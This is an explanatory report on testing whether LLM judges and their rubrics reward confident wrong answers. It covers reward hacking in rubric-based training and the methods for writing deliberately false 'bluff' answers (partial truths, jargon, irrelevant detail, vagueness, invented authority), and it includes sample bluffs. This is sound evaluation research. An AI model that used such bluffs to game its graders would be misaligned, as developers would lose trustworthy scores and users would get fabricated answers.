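# Rubric canary tests: checking whether an LLM judge's rubric rewards a confident wrong answer

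## What is a rubric canary test?

A rubric canary test checks whether a language model used for grading gives undeserved marks to a wrong answer that reads well. The tester writes such an answer on purpose and has the model grade it.

A marking scheme for the question "Why is it colder in winter than in summer?" might give most of its credit to an answer that "explains the cause clearly". Someone could answer that winter comes when the Earth's oval orbit takes it farthest from the sun, which weakens the sunlight. This answer is short and orderly, but false. The seasons come from the tilt of the Earth's axis, and the Earth is closest to the sun in early January, in the middle of the northern winter. But the answer does explain a cause clearly, so a grader that follows the scheme's wording has no reason to withhold the marks.

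Published examples are similar. *RubricArmor* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a criterion that didn't define "convergence", so an answer that described the concept wrongly got full marks. In its other example, an answer correctly names Paris as the capital of France but places it in Asia, and loses no marks because the rubric checks only the capital's name. *PReMISE* (Roy, Pujari and colleagues, 2026) gives the hypothetical example of a shop that accepts returns of electronics within 30 days. If the rubric asks for a "helpful, factual, and clear" reply, a fluent answer that invents a 60-day window may still score highly. The word "factual" does little to prevent this because the rubric doesn't state the correct return window.

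### Judges, rubrics and scores

An LLM judge is a large language model (LLM), the kind of system behind chatbots, that grades answers. Developers use one for work such as medical advice or legal analysis, which software cannot check mechanically the way it can verify a sum or run a piece of code. Human experts can grade such work, but RAND, the American research organisation, says the cost and slowness of expert grading limit evaluation at scale.

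A rubric is a written list of criteria, usually weighted, by which the judge scores an answer. A criterion is one requirement in that list. In the simplest arrangement the judge returns one of two verdicts on each criterion, met or unmet. Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Autorubric*, an open-source framework for this kind of grading, put each criterion to the judge in a separate call, to reduce the risk that a good impression on one point colours the verdict on another. The weighted score is then a fraction:

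score = (sum of the weights of the criteria met) ÷ (sum of the positive weights)

*Rubricon* (Tkachenko, Goh et al., 2026) uses this formula with weights of 5 for critical criteria, 3 for major ones and 1 for minor ones. Suppose the rubric for the winter question has three criteria: the answer explains the cause clearly (5), connects the cause to the temperatures people notice (3), and stays under 100 words (1). The false answer about the orbit meets all three and scores 9/9, while a correct 150-word answer about the tilt of the axis scores only 8/9.

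Some rubrics also give faults negative weights. If an irrelevant digression has a weight of -2, adding one to the orbit answer lowers its score to 7/9, because the penalty changes only the numerator. Rao and Callison-Burch limit the score to between 0 and 1, so heavy penalties cannot push it below zero. *Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal, Wang and colleagues, 2025) instead phrases faults as virtues, such as "The response avoids misinformation", and gives them a positive weight of 0.9, compared with 1.0 for an essential criterion. An answer with almost no content contains no misinformation, so it gets the 0.9 under this phrasing but would get nothing under a negative weight.

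The judge can also combine the criteria itself. In a second variant that Gunjal and colleagues tried, the judge receives the whole rubric, with each criterion labeled by importance, and returns a single rating from 1 to 10. The labels then guide its judgment rather than set a fixed calculation, and it is harder to trace an undeserved rating to the criterion that allowed it.

People use these scores to evaluate models and to train them. Evaluation includes ranking models and deciding whether a system is good enough to release. In *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?*, Peng, Qi and colleagues (2026) call rubric scoring a widely used paradigm in model evaluation. A well-known example is HealthBench, a set of 5,000 clinical conversations for which physicians wrote the rubrics. In reinforcement learning, a model produces answers, each answer receives a number, and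 the training algorithm shifts the model towards the kind of answer that got high numbers. Gunjal and colleagues used rubric scores as those numbers. Their model wrote 16 answers to each prompt, and a judge scored them against a rubric for that prompt. According to the survey *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), the attraction of this approach is that it extends reinforcement learning to tasks that have no mechanically checkable answer.

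In an evaluation, a loose criterion ranks some model too high. In training, the process reinforces whatever raises the model's score, and Yang and colleagues warn that the model can find a poor answer that scores well and keep producing it, which is usually called reward hacking. Expert rubrics are expensive (Tkachenko and colleagues mention datasets that required hundreds of physicians or bankers), so language models now write many of them, and developers have less control over the wording than they might like.

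### The bluff and the honest baseline

The false answer about the orbit is a bluff, which in this report means an answer written to look confident and complete even though it is wrong or empty in substance. A canary test scores one or more bluffs under a rubric to see whether they earn marks they should not.

The tester scores the bluff alongside an honest baseline, which is a correct answer to the same question or, where the evidence does not settle the question, a properly cautious one. Without a baseline, the bluff's score is hard to interpret. A score of 60 out of 100 could be generous or harsh, depending on what a good answer would have received. A rubric could also give every bluff a low score simply because it gives every answer a low score, in which case it would be useless for telling good answers from bluffs.

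*ImpossibleRubrics* (Qin, Xie and colleagues, 2026) gives a case where caution is the right answer. The task is to give one definitive probability that the drug ivermectin prevents certain COVID-19 outcomes, using only a small packet of documents as evidence. The packet reports no trials on preventing infection and supplies no such probability. A language model wrote a 100-point rubric that gave 15 points for a single percentage, another 15 for the absence of hedging, and up to 20 for the figure 0.0%, on the reasoning that no trials meant no chance of a benefit. The bluff, which asserted 0.0%, scored 100 points, while the honest baseline, which explained that the packet supports no estimate, scored 36.

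The attack answer's score of 100 shows that the rubric lets a false claim through. Because the honest baseline scored only 36, a model trained on this rubric would also learn to replace an honest answer with a fabricated one. Qin and colleagues therefore count a rubric as exploited when the attack answer scores at least as high as the honest baseline and violates a certificate, which is an independent record of what the evidence permits.

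### The wording and the judge

When a confident wrong answer scores well, either the rubric or the judge may be at fault. Roy and colleagues measure the two as a pair, because the same judge with a different rubric is a different evaluator, and anyone who uses the scores depends on the combination.

In the winter example, the rubric's wording caused the wrong score, because the judge applied "explains the cause clearly" as written. If the tester changes the criterion to "states that the tilt of the Earth's axis causes the seasons", a competent judge will mark it unmet, and the orbit answer's score will drop from 9/9 to 4/9. If the orbit answer still gets the 5 points after the change, the judge is at fault, and better wording may not fix the problem.

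Judges do fail in this second way. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) reports an experiment that reversed the meaning of the criterion without changing the answers being judged. It used 1,000 HealthBench conversations with answers from two model families, Gemma and LLaMA. A judge that reads the criterion should usually reverse its verdict too. The judge reversed its verdict for 16.8% of the Gemma answers and 32.2% of the LLaMA answers. Some of the unchanged verdicts may be legitimate, since an answer that never mentions rest fails both "recommends rest" and "advises against rest". Such answers would have to be very common to explain the whole shortfall, though, so it seems more likely that the judge was often responding to something other than the criterion.

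Researchers who want to study the effect of a rubric's wording therefore keep the judge fixed and vary the rubric. Qin and colleagues had eleven models write rubrics for the same tasks, and used the same judge and attacking model throughout. Someone who plans to use a particular rubric with a particular judge can start by testing them together. Separating their effects becomes more important if the judge rewards a bluff and someone has to decide what to change.

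### Why agreement with human graders can miss the weakness

Researchers usually validate an LLM judge by having people grade a sample of the same answers and counting how often the verdicts match. *Why Don't You Know?* (2026), a paper on how language models express uncertainty, is a typical example. A human annotator labelled 50 answers from each model for each type of question, and the judge agreed with the annotator 98% to 100% of the time. This is a reasonable check for short factual questions, but it only measures how the judge does on the answers in the sample, and few of those may be both polished and wrong.

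A judge can agree with human graders on almost every answer and still accept every convincing falsehood. Suppose one answer in a hundred is a convincing falsehood, and the judge accepts all of these but grades everything else correctly. Its agreement with human graders is 99%. A random sample of 50 answers has about a 60% chance of containing no such falsehood, in which case the measured agreement is 100%. The error matters little while these falsehoods are rare, but training a model against the judge will make them common, and a developer tuning a system for a higher score may do the same.

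In *Evaluating Large Language Models at Evaluating Instruction Following*, Zeng, Yu and colleagues (2023) asked models to pick the better answer in 419 pairs where only one answer followed the instruction. GPT-4 chose correctly in 93.5% of the 100 pairs drawn from existing datasets. In the other 319, the worse answer tended to have a more polished tone or better format, and GPT-4's accuracy fell to 73.1%, where guessing would give 50%. The size of the drop is weak evidence about current judges, because the models are old and the researchers had filtered most of the harder pairs to keep those that ChatGPT-based graders tended to get wrong. Still, anyone who had looked only at the first 100 pairs would have thought GPT-4 a nearly reliable grader. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) reports a similar problem with judges that label outputs as harmful or harmless, whose high validation scores can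 fail to carry over to the unusual text that attacks produce.

Agreement among several judges is even weaker evidence, because they can all misread a loose criterion in the same way. Ordinary data are still of some use. When Roy and colleagues compared six sources of rubrics, a method called Auto-Rubric produced the rubrics that best predicted human preferences, and these were also the hardest to fool. But attacks on them still succeeded about 30% of the time, and nobody could have worked out that figure from their accuracy on ordinary answers.

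### Published versions, and other canaries

"Rubric canary test" is an informal name for a kind of check that researchers run under several other names. One of the closest is what Qin and colleagues call stress-testing, in which the judge scores the attack answer and the honest baseline under the same rubric without knowing which is which. Yang and colleagues make the check part of writing a rubric, and they count an attack only if the answer gets full marks and a separate model confirms a defect that substantially lowers its quality. Roy and colleagues attack one criterion at a time, and a verifier that sees neither the attacker's strategy nor the judge's score decides whether a high-scoring answer is genuine. Tkachenko and colleagues use a related step, negative probing, to find criteria missing from a rubric.

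*Many Voices, One Reward* (2026) describes a looser version called rubric hacking. For each of 400 prompts, GPT-4o wrote an answer meant to satisfy the rubric but be poor in ways the rubric didn't cover, then rated the answer's quality from 0 to 10. A low rating suggests that the rubric has large gaps. Because the design has no honest baseline and the same model writes and rates the answers, it works better for comparing rubrics than for measuring how bad any one rubric is.

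All of these procedures show the attacking model the rubric. A tester can also write a bluff in advance, from the question alone, and reuse it on any rubric. This takes less work, but the test is easier for a rubric to pass. The related *RubricRobustness* takes answers the judge has already scored and damages them, by reversing statements, deleting parts or adding irrelevant text, to see whether the score falls. In its tests of two grading systems, the judges reliably lowered the score for reversed statements but often didn't for irrelevant text.

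The word "canary", from the caged birds that warned miners of gas, has other uses in AI evaluation. Benchmark creators put unique marker strings in their files so that developers can filter them out of training data. A model that can recite the string reveals that it has seen the files. In privacy auditing, *ContextLeak* (2025) hides a random 64-character string, or a false statement such as "The sun rises in the west", in a model's private context and checks whether queries can extract it. *Detecting Sleeper Agents in Large Language Models via Semantic Drift Analysis* (2025) inserts simple questions with known answers, such as the capital of France, to see whether a model's replies have drifted from their normal form. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (Wahi, 2026) uses the term for test cases that no honest system can pass, so that a perfect score is evidence of cheating. A rubric canary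 test plants a confident wrong answer to check whether the judge's rubric rewards it.

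## Why can a confident wrong answer earn high marks?

A confident wrong answer can earn high marks because the rubric gives marks for something other than being right, or because the judge gives marks that the rubric does not allow. A better judge only helps with the second problem. It can make the first one worse, because a judge that applies a bad criterion more faithfully will reward confident wrong answers more reliably.

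### Criteria that check for presence

An answer can earn the points for a criterion such as "cites a source" with any citation, even one to an article that does not exist, so someone who knows nothing about the subject can earn them.

*Eat Your Precision* (2026), a paper on training models with rubrics, calls a criterion presence-based if it tests whether the answer contains something, and absence-based if it tests whether the answer avoids something, such as a false claim. A presence-based criterion is weak if it names a topic or a feature but leaves out the fact, as in "discusses the treatment options". "Correctly states that X" is also presence-based, but a competent judge will fail an answer that gets X wrong.

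*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei et al., 2026) sorted rubric criteria by type and found that 90.2% were presence-based. Of all the criteria, 49.4% required a specific assertion, such as "States that plasma volume increases more than red cell mass during pregnancy". Only 3.3% required just a mention of a topic, fewer than the "cites a source" example might suggest.

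But a criterion that requires one true statement does not cover the rest of the answer. A medical answer that contains every required fact and then recommends ten times the safe dose still meets all of those criteria. To penalize the dose, the rubric needs a criterion like "The answer contains no medically incorrect statements or internal contradictions." Criteria of this type made up 3.6% of the total.

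Some criteria require a correct answer but don't say what it is. *The Hitchhikers Guide to Rubric Quality Understanding and Enrichment* (Aich, Qi and colleagues, 2026) calls this fault ungrounded verification, one of nine it lists based on experts' critiques of 85 rubrics. In its example, the task is to compute the totals of 30 invoices, and the rubric gives 10 points if "Totals are correct". The wording is clear, but the rubric doesn't list the totals, so the judge has to compute all 30 itself or trust the answer's figures. Whether a confident wrong answer gets the 10 points depends on which the judge does.

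### Missing criteria and misplaced weight

A rubric can also lack a criterion for what is wrong with an answer. Aich and colleagues give the example of a request for a 200-word email with a subject line, where the rubric has one criterion for professional tone and another for grammar and spelling. A judge can apply both criteria correctly and still give full marks to a polite, grammatical 900-word email with no subject line. This fault is hard to avoid altogether, because a rubric's author can list what a good answer needs but can't foresee every way an answer can be bad.

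Even when a rubric has a criterion for the essential point, that criterion may carry too little weight. In another example from Aich and colleagues, the rubric for a memo on whether to keep a software project frozen gives 5 points for the correct filename, 5 for reporting a certain figure, 5 for clear headings and only 1 for the right recommendation. A memo that makes the wrong recommendation but meets the other three criteria still scores 15 out of 16.

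That rubric is an invented example, but Aich and colleagues also looked for the problem in 60 rubrics that human experts had written for two benchmarks, GDPval (professional work) and Terminal-Bench (tasks at a computer's command line). For each task, GPT-5.5 simulated a panel of five experts, who voted on whether each criterion was essential. In 12 rubrics, every criterion got the same support, so there was no ranking to compare with the weights. In the other 48, the weights tended to rise slightly with the votes (an average rank correlation of 0.195). The correlation was negative in 10 of those 48, so those rubrics tended to give more points for criteria that the panel thought less essential.

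They also calculated how much of the score an answer could keep if it failed one core criterion, meaning one that most of the panel called essential, and met all the others. When all weights are positive, the worst case is

score kept = 1 − (smallest weight of any core criterion ÷ sum of all weights)

The average over the 60 rubrics was 0.95. Rubric length explains part of this, since a rubric with 20 equally weighted criteria gives exactly 0.95 to an answer that misses one, even if the rubric's author made no mistake. The finding about backward weights also depends on trusting simulated experts over the real experts who chose the weights. Still, an answer that is wrong on a single essential point can get a nearly perfect score if that point has a low weight, whatever the reason for the weight.

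### Rubrics that contain the error

Some rubrics give full marks only to wrong answers. A rubric for the winter question would have this fault if it gave 5 points to an answer that "explains that the Earth is farther from the sun in winter".

The ivermectin case from Qin and colleagues shows that a rubric can reward a confident wrong answer even when the source material contains no false facts. The question required a single unhedged probability and complete faithfulness to the source material, and no answer could provide both. The rubric, written by a Claude Sonnet model, still included criteria requiring a number, so it had to specify which number would earn the points. A note to the grader gave 0.0% as the only defensible answer, on the grounds that no trial existed.

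This confuses a lack of evidence about an effect with evidence that there is no effect. If nobody has run a trial, the drug may still work, and the packet gives no basis for a probability of zero.

Other parts of the rubric made the mistake worse. The packet had only evidence of very low certainty about hospital patients, but the rubric accepted either 0.0% or a figure near 50.0% for them, so two contradictory answers could each earn up to 20 points. An answer could earn up to 15 more by justifying its number with the formal definition of "very low certainty", which is easy to do when bluffing. Under another note, a refusal got none of the 30 points for format and at most partial credit for content. An honest answer therefore couldn't score above 70 if the judge followed the notes, which helps explain why the honest baseline scored 36.

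The judge in this case worked as Qin and colleagues intended, applying the rubric literally. All eleven models they tested produced exploitable rubrics, though at quite different rates.

### What deliberate damage does to a rubric

Aich and colleagues also deliberately introduced faults into good rubrics. To create the fault they call hackability, they had a language model rewrite half of the criteria in each of the 60 expert rubrics so that those criteria depended on surface features that are easy to inflate, such as a keyword, a heading, the answer's length, or the mention of a term whether or not the answer was right about it. In the winter example, "states that the tilt of the Earth's axis causes the seasons" might become "mentions the Earth's axis".

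The simulated experts then voted on the new criteria. The measure was the content validity ratio, which psychologists have used since the 1970s to check questionnaires:

ratio = (votes for "essential" − half the panel) ÷ (half the panel)

The ratio runs from −1, if nobody thinks the criterion essential, to 1, if everybody does. The average ratio fell by about 0.70. With a panel of five, each vote changes the ratio by 0.4, so the average criterion lost about 1.75 votes. Only half of the criteria had changed, so if the others kept their votes, each rewritten criterion lost about 3.5 votes out of five. The drop was 2.83 standard deviations (Cohen's d), the largest effect in the study, and 2.51 when three other models did the scoring.

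The effect on the experts' opinion of the rubric is large. But Aich and colleagues did not grade any answers with the damaged rubrics, so their experiment doesn't show how many marks a confident wrong answer would gain under them.

It does give some evidence on whether one can find these faults by reading the rubric. Claude Opus 4.8 was given 480 damaged rubrics and the 60 originals, and asked to name the fault in each or say there was none. It was right 56.7% of the time. It recognised only 18% of the undamaged rubrics as sound, and it missed all 60 cases of ungrounded verification, the fault in the invoice example. A statistical classifier named the fault in the damaged rubrics with 75.0% accuracy, but it used the differences between each damaged rubric and its original, which someone checking a new rubric wouldn't have. If inspection is this unreliable, there is good reason to test the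 rubric on an actual bad answer.

### Judges that favour polish

A judge can also go wrong when the rubric is sound. *Verifying Agents in Rubric-Graded Environments* (2026) defines over-acceptance as a judge marking a criterion met when a human grader marked it unmet, and over-rejection as the reverse. In training, over-acceptance may reinforce bad answers, while over-rejection withholds credit from good ones and can slow learning. Only over-acceptance can help a confident wrong answer. Judges with similar overall accuracy can differ in which mistake they make more often, so accuracy alone doesn't show how vulnerable a judge is to such answers.

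One possible source of over-acceptance is a preference for formatted answers. *Judging the Judges* (2026) gave five judges pairs of answers with identical content, one in plain prose and one in Markdown, a markup for headings, bullet points and bold type. Four of the five strongly preferred the formatted version, while GPT-4o was closer to neutral. On a sample of 30 pairs, those four judges chose the formatted answer 73% to 97% of the time, compared with an average of 57% for two human annotators. Because the content was the same, this shows only that formatting can decide a tie. It may not outweigh an error, and a judge that checks one narrow criterion at a time has less opportunity to favor formatting.

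A confident tone also has a modest effect on the verdict, and the size of that effect depends a good deal on the judge's instructions. *Faithful or Fabricated* (2026) made one of two candidate answers more assertive. Under an ordinary judging prompt, the probability of a verdict in that answer's favour rose by 0.04 to 0.11, depending on the judge. One alternative prompt reduced the shift to 0.02 or less, and another increased it to between 0.08 and 0.14.

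*JudgeProfile* (2026), which relates judges' preferences to attributes of the answers, also finds that judges favour assertive answers. Assertiveness predicts their preferences with 64.9% accuracy, where chance would be 50%. But depth and elaboration each reach 64.7%, and fuller answers may simply sound more assertive. Judges also favour cautious framing, though it is a weaker predictor (57.5%). These results don't suggest that a confident tone alone can earn a wrong answer high marks.

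Human ratings can have a similar weakness. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) looked at 90 answers from HelpSteer2, a dataset with ratings for correctness and overall helpfulness. The description of the correctness rating calls for a fact check, but the two ratings had a correlation of 0.94. Some correlation is expected because correct answers are usually more helpful, but one this high suggests that the raters often recorded the same general impression twice. A developer who tunes a judge to match such ratings will get one that scores general impressions.

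### Judges that misapply the criterion

Mahmoud and colleagues also catalogued the ways judges wrongly mark criteria as met, and *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) summarises their results in three patterns. In 36.0% of the failures, the criterion had two parts and the judge accepted an answer that satisfied only one. In 34.6%, the answer never made the required claim, but the judge inferred it from the context. In the other 29.4%, the judge accepted a related idea, or just the right general topic, in place of the specific claim. A judge would make this last mistake if it credited the orbit answer with explaining the tilt of the axis because both concern the Earth and the sun.

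All of these mistakes help an answer that stays vague on the crucial point. The survey notes that weak and strong judges make them in the same proportions and suggests this points to a fundamental limitation. That seems too strong, because a strong judge could make a tenth as many mistakes in the same proportions.

*Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* reports over-acceptance among 23 cases where human raters had marked a criterion as unmet. Some of these cases involved answers that contradicted themselves. No judge got more than 8 of the 23 right (34.8%).

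*Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* reversed rubric criteria from HealthBench and found that the judge reversed its verdict for fewer than a third of the answers. This result may not help explain why current judges reward confident wrong answers, because the judge was Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an open model with about 7 billion parameters, very small by current standards. Another small model, Mistral-7B, wrote the reversed criteria, and the researchers checked them by hand.

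The detailed results show that the judge mostly erred by being too strict. It called both the original criterion and its opposite unmet for 82.4% of the Gemma answers and 64.7% of the LLaMA answers, and called both met for only 0.8% and 3.1%. A judge that misreads criteria this way would give low marks to a bluff, but also to an honest answer.

A companion experiment raises more concern about bluffs. This time the researchers kept the criterion fixed and had Mistral-7B write two answers, one to satisfy it and one to violate it. The judge accepted the first and rejected the second in 37.7% of 493 pairs. The paper's breakdown of the other pairs implies that the judge accepted 59% of the answers written to satisfy the criterion and 40% of those written to violate it. Some answers may not have come out as intended, despite a manual check, but a gap of about 20 points is still poor. These results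 show that a judge can fail badly at applying a rubric as written, but not how often a large current model does so.

The same paper reports that a classifier could predict the judge's verdict from the text of the criterion alone, with a balanced accuracy between 0.80 and 0.88. (Balanced accuracy is the average of a classifier's accuracy on the two verdicts, so guessing gives 0.5.) The researchers think the wording of a criterion may influence the verdict regardless of the answer. At least part of the classifier's accuracy has a simpler explanation, which is that some criteria are hard to meet and most answers fail them.

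### Judges without the material to check a claim

Sometimes the rubric is sound and the judge reads it correctly, but the judge has no way of knowing whether a claim is true. *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak, 2026) describes a system that looked up three passages to answer a question about the average cost of adding a second floor to a house, then replied that the passages did not allow it to determine the cost. A judge that saw only this answer found nothing wrong with it in three separate runs. When the judge also saw the passages, it flagged the answer, because one passage gave a range of $100 to $300 per square foot. This false answer was cautious, but a judge that can't see the source is equally unable to tell a real figure from an invented one.

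Kumar and colleagues at the company Hosho measured the effect by running the same judges with and without the source document. One test used 1,100 claims that people had labelled as supported or unsupported by a document. Gemini 2.5 Flash, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 had balanced accuracies between 0.565 and 0.587 without the document, and between 0.775 and 0.795 with it.

A judge predictably does little better than chance when it has to say whether a document it hasn't seen supports a claim. The more informative result is that the choice of judge made little difference. The most expensive of the three costs 10 to 17 times as much as the cheapest, but their scores without the document differed by only 0.022.

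A second test used answers in which people had marked the erroneous passages. It scored judges by F1, which combines the share of errors a judge finds with the share of its reported errors that are real. Opus 4.8 scored 0.217 without the source, lower than the 0.336 a mid-tier judge scored with it.

Judges without the source aren't always lenient. In the second test, they flagged 73% to 80% of the text in answers that contained no errors, compared with 25% to 57% when they had the source. On a set of news summaries, the judge without the article caught 93% of the false sentences but also flagged 80% of the true ones. With the article, it caught 84% of the false sentences and flagged 31% of the true ones. So without the source, one judge may pass a confident wrong answer because it can't detect the error, while another may reject that answer along with nearly everything else.

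The source's effect on the number of errors a judge finds is less certain. In one comparison, when a language model matched the judge's complaints to 562 marked errors, the judge found 366 without the source and 514 with it. Under a stricter rule based on overlapping quotations, there was no gain. That rule has its own flaw, because it gives credit for quoting a faulty passage even if the complaint is about something else. The results on balanced accuracy and F1 are safer evidence because they do not depend on either matching method.

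Examining the answer more closely did not make up for the missing source. When Kumar and colleagues added a check for internal contradictions, the share of errors that the judge found fell from 65% to 30%, because the errors contradicted the source and not the rest of the answer. A well-written bluff also has no internal contradictions for such a check to find.

The kind of material the judge sees also matters. A common shortcut is to show it one good answer instead of the source. For questions with a single correct answer, this gave a balanced accuracy of 0.919, compared with 0.852 with the background material and 0.645 with neither. For news summaries, adding a good reference summary alongside the article lowered balanced accuracy from 0.769 to 0.618, mainly because the judge flagged true sentences that the reference summary left out. The first result comes from an exploratory run, and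 both rest on one dataset and one judge. But the pattern makes sense, because a good summary doesn't rule out other summaries the way a correct date rules out other dates.

### Which faults a bluff can expose

A bluff exposes a fault in a rubric only if it contains an error that the fault lets through. Any fluent falsehood will test a criterion like "explains the cause clearly". A missing criterion shows up only if the bluff is bad on the missing point, so the orbit answer can't reveal that a medical rubric has no criterion for dosage. A rubric that contains an error gives high marks only to a bluff that makes the same error. The honest baseline may detect this fault better, because it loses marks for being right, whichever bluff is used.

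A test of whether a judge needs the source must use a bluff that only the source can refute. Judges can catch some errors from general knowledge. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, for example, all three LLM judges caught the false claim that an SD card needs no power supply. A low score for a bluff with this kind of error doesn't show how the same judge would treat an invented figure from a company's accounts.

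Different faults can produce the same high score. Suppose the orbit answer gets all 5 points for the main criterion of the winter rubric. If the criterion is "explains the cause clearly", the fault is in the rubric, which doesn't require the cause to be correct. If it is "states the correct cause", the judge may have lacked the facts to check the answer, or may have the cause wrong itself. If it is "states that the tilt of the Earth's axis causes the seasons", the judge gave credit to an answer that was on the right topic but didn't make the required claim. The total is 9/9 in every case. A breakdown by criterion shows where the points came from, and in the first and last cases the criterion's wording then shows whether the rubric or the judge was at fault. In the second case, the breakdown and the wording don't show whether the judge lacked the facts or had them wrong.

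Low scores are also ambiguous. The orbit answer may score 4/9 because it never mentions the tilt, or because the judge marks the tilt criterion unmet for nearly every answer, as Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct might. The same judge would give a correct answer about the tilt the 5 points in the first case, but probably not in the second.

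## How is a bluffing answer written and checked?

To write a bluff, a tester can start with a question that has a secure answer key, which is an independent record of what is true or of what the evidence allows. The tester chooses a single fault and writes an answer that otherwise matches a good one. The tester then uses the key to confirm that the answer is wrong, and also confirms that the fault matters to the task. These steps make the score easier to interpret because they leave fewer possible reasons for a high or low one.

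### Choosing a question with a secure answer key

An answer key is secure if the tester can defend it without relying on the rubric or the judge. A tester who takes the correct answer from the rubric can't discover an error in the rubric. The tester can't rely on the judge's opinion either, because the test checks whether that judge rewards wrong answers.

Even an easy question may need more precise wording. If the question is why winter is colder than summer, the bluffing answer might be that the Earth is farther from the sun in winter. The Earth is farthest from the sun in early July, which is winter in the southern hemisphere, so a reader there could fairly object that the answer has the distance right and only the explanation wrong. Adding "in the northern hemisphere" to the question makes the distance wrong too.

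For a question like this, the key can be a single sentence. It has to be longer when the evidence doesn't settle the question, because several answers may be honest and several dishonest. The certificates of Qin and colleagues are keys of this longer kind. Each one states why nobody can honestly draw the requested conclusion, what an honest answer has to do, and which claims the documents don't support. It also lists any evidence against the conclusion, likely tricks such as piling up citations, and the statements an answer must, may or must not make. Qin and colleagues drafted the certificates from retrieved sources. An automated audit then used only the question and documents to work out why each question was unanswerable. Finally, one author inspected and revised all 169 certificates by hand.

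An early version of one certificate was still wrong because it treated overclaiming as a violation in only one direction. The question was whether vitamin D reduces mortality, and it had to be answered yes or no, though the documents couldn't support either. A confident "No, it does not reduce mortality" passed as honest. That answer treated insufficient evidence as proof of no effect, the same mistake as in the ivermectin rubric, and dismissed a statistically significant result in the opposite direction. Qin and colleagues rewrote the certificate so that an unsupported definite answer in either direction violates it. They then confirmed that the "no" answer failed, and a separate blind audit found that the new version penalised both overclaims.

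If nobody had noticed the mistake, a rubric that gave full marks to the confident "no" would have passed the test. A tester might also have used that answer as the honest baseline. If a question calls for a yes or no but the evidence supports neither, it is worth grading both answers against the key before using the key in a test.

### Limiting the bluff to one fault

The fault should concern what the question asks about. In the winter question, that is the cause of the cold.

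A tester usually learns less from a bluff with several faults than from a bluff with one. Suppose an answer blames the orbit, cites an invented study and drifts into the history of the calendar. If it gets a low score, the judge may have penalised only the digression, and the tester could wrongly conclude that the rubric catches false causes. A perfect score would be easier to interpret, because it would mean the rubric missed all three faults, but the tester can't count on getting one.

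A single fault can still affect more than one sentence. The orbit answer claims that sunlight is weaker in winter because of the distance, and this second error follows from the first. If the tester corrected only the second error, the answer would no longer make sense, and the judge might reject it for that reason rather than for the original error.

### Matching everything else

The honest baseline for the winter question could read: "Winter is colder because the Earth's axis is tilted. In winter our hemisphere leans away from the sun, so sunlight arrives at a lower angle and spreads over more ground. The days are also shorter, so the ground has less time to warm."

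A matching bluff would be: "Winter is colder because the Earth's orbit is oval. In winter our planet is farthest away from the sun, so sunlight arrives weaker and brings less heat to the ground. The days are also shorter, which leaves less time for the ground to warm."

The bluffing answer and the correct answer each have three sentences and 44 words, and they share the same last sentence. Both score 9/9 under the original winter rubric, which includes the criterion that the answer "explains the cause clearly", so the rubric doesn't distinguish between them. The correct answer used earlier was longer and lost a point for its length, so that comparison was also affected by length.

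The bluff also needs to match the answer it is compared with in format and tone, since some judges favour formatted answers. If only the bluff has headings and it wins, the tester can't tell whether the headings were the reason. A carelessly written bluff is probably a worse mistake, because it may lose marks for untidiness and lead the tester to trust a rubric that never caught the error.

A convenient way to get a match is to start from an existing answer. Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) did this in *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* to test the grading model they used when training another model to answer questions about images. They gave a language model the question, the existing answer and the rubric, and asked it to rewrite the answer to have a specified failure but still look natural. They did not require the new answer to fail every criterion, which also helps to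 keep the fault narrow.

The attacks of Roy and colleagues are less closely matched to the reference answers. Their attacking model is given a good reference answer but can add more headings, jargon or citations than the reference has. This is a reasonable way to test whether any disguise works, but it is less useful for testing whether the rubric catches a particular error, because the attack answer and the reference differ in too many ways.

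To measure how much formatting affects the score, a tester can write a second bluff with the same error and more elaborate formatting, then compare the two bluffs' scores.

### Five kinds of fault

Roy and colleagues give their attacking model one of six strategies at a time, and Yu and colleagues sort their bad answers into four categories. Together with Qin and colleagues' unanswerable questions, these strategies and categories cover five main kinds of fault.

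The simplest bluffing answer reaches a wrong conclusion through reasoning that looks sound. Suppose a shop cuts the price of a $100 coat by 20% and then by another 10%, and the question is what the coat costs now. The bluff could read: "The first cut brings the price down to $80. The second takes off another 10%, so the coat now costs $70." The correct price is $72. Roy and colleagues call their version partial truth, a mixture of correct information with subtle errors or misleading conclusions. Yu and colleagues call their category "wrong-but-plausible". This kind of bluff tests whether the rubric gives marks for the result or only for the working.

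Technical language can also take the place of an answer. If the question is whether a tenant may end a lease early, the bluff could read: "The termination profile of the tenancy depends on the interaction of its temporal and notice provisions. On a proper construction, those provisions determine the tenant's position." This sounds like legal advice but doesn't say whether the tenant may leave. Roy and colleagues call the strategy complexity obfuscation. In the two forms Yu and colleagues describe, the answer either replaces a name or value with an authoritative-sounding description, or presents complicated mathematics and claims that it simplifies to the desired result, without giving that result.

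A third kind of bluff fills the answer with irrelevant detail. If the question is how long to boil an egg so that the yolk stays soft, the bluff might be, "Hens lay white or brown eggs depending on their breed. Fresh eggs sink in water, while old ones float." Both sentences are true, but neither helps. Both groups include this fault, and Yu and colleagues' version is fluent and authoritative but off topic. This kind of bluff can expose a rubric that checks accuracy and style but not whether the answer addresses the question.

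A bluffing answer can avoid being wrong by being vague. For example, if a company's documents show that a rival product does the same job at half the price, and the question is whether to renew the current contract, the bluff could say, "Renewal may offer real advantages, though much depends on the company's priorities. A balanced decision will weigh the cost against long-term value." Roy and colleagues call this hedging and vagueness. Yu and colleagues' closest category is "no-final-answer", for answers that discuss the problem at length but never commit to a solution.

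The last kind is a definite claim where the evidence doesn't allow one. Suppose the only evidence is interviews with 12 customers, and the question is what share of all customers will pay for an app. A bluff might read: "Of all our customers, 75% will pay for the app. Nine of the 12 people we interviewed said that they would." The interview figure is correct, but it can't support a precise claim about all customers. The questions from Qin and colleagues can prompt this fault in six ways. For example, a question may rest on a false premise, ask for a complete list that nobody could compile from the documents, or require a single answer when credible sources conflict. The false authority strategy from Roy and colleagues is closely related, because it uses invented studies, statistics or experts in place of the missing evidence.

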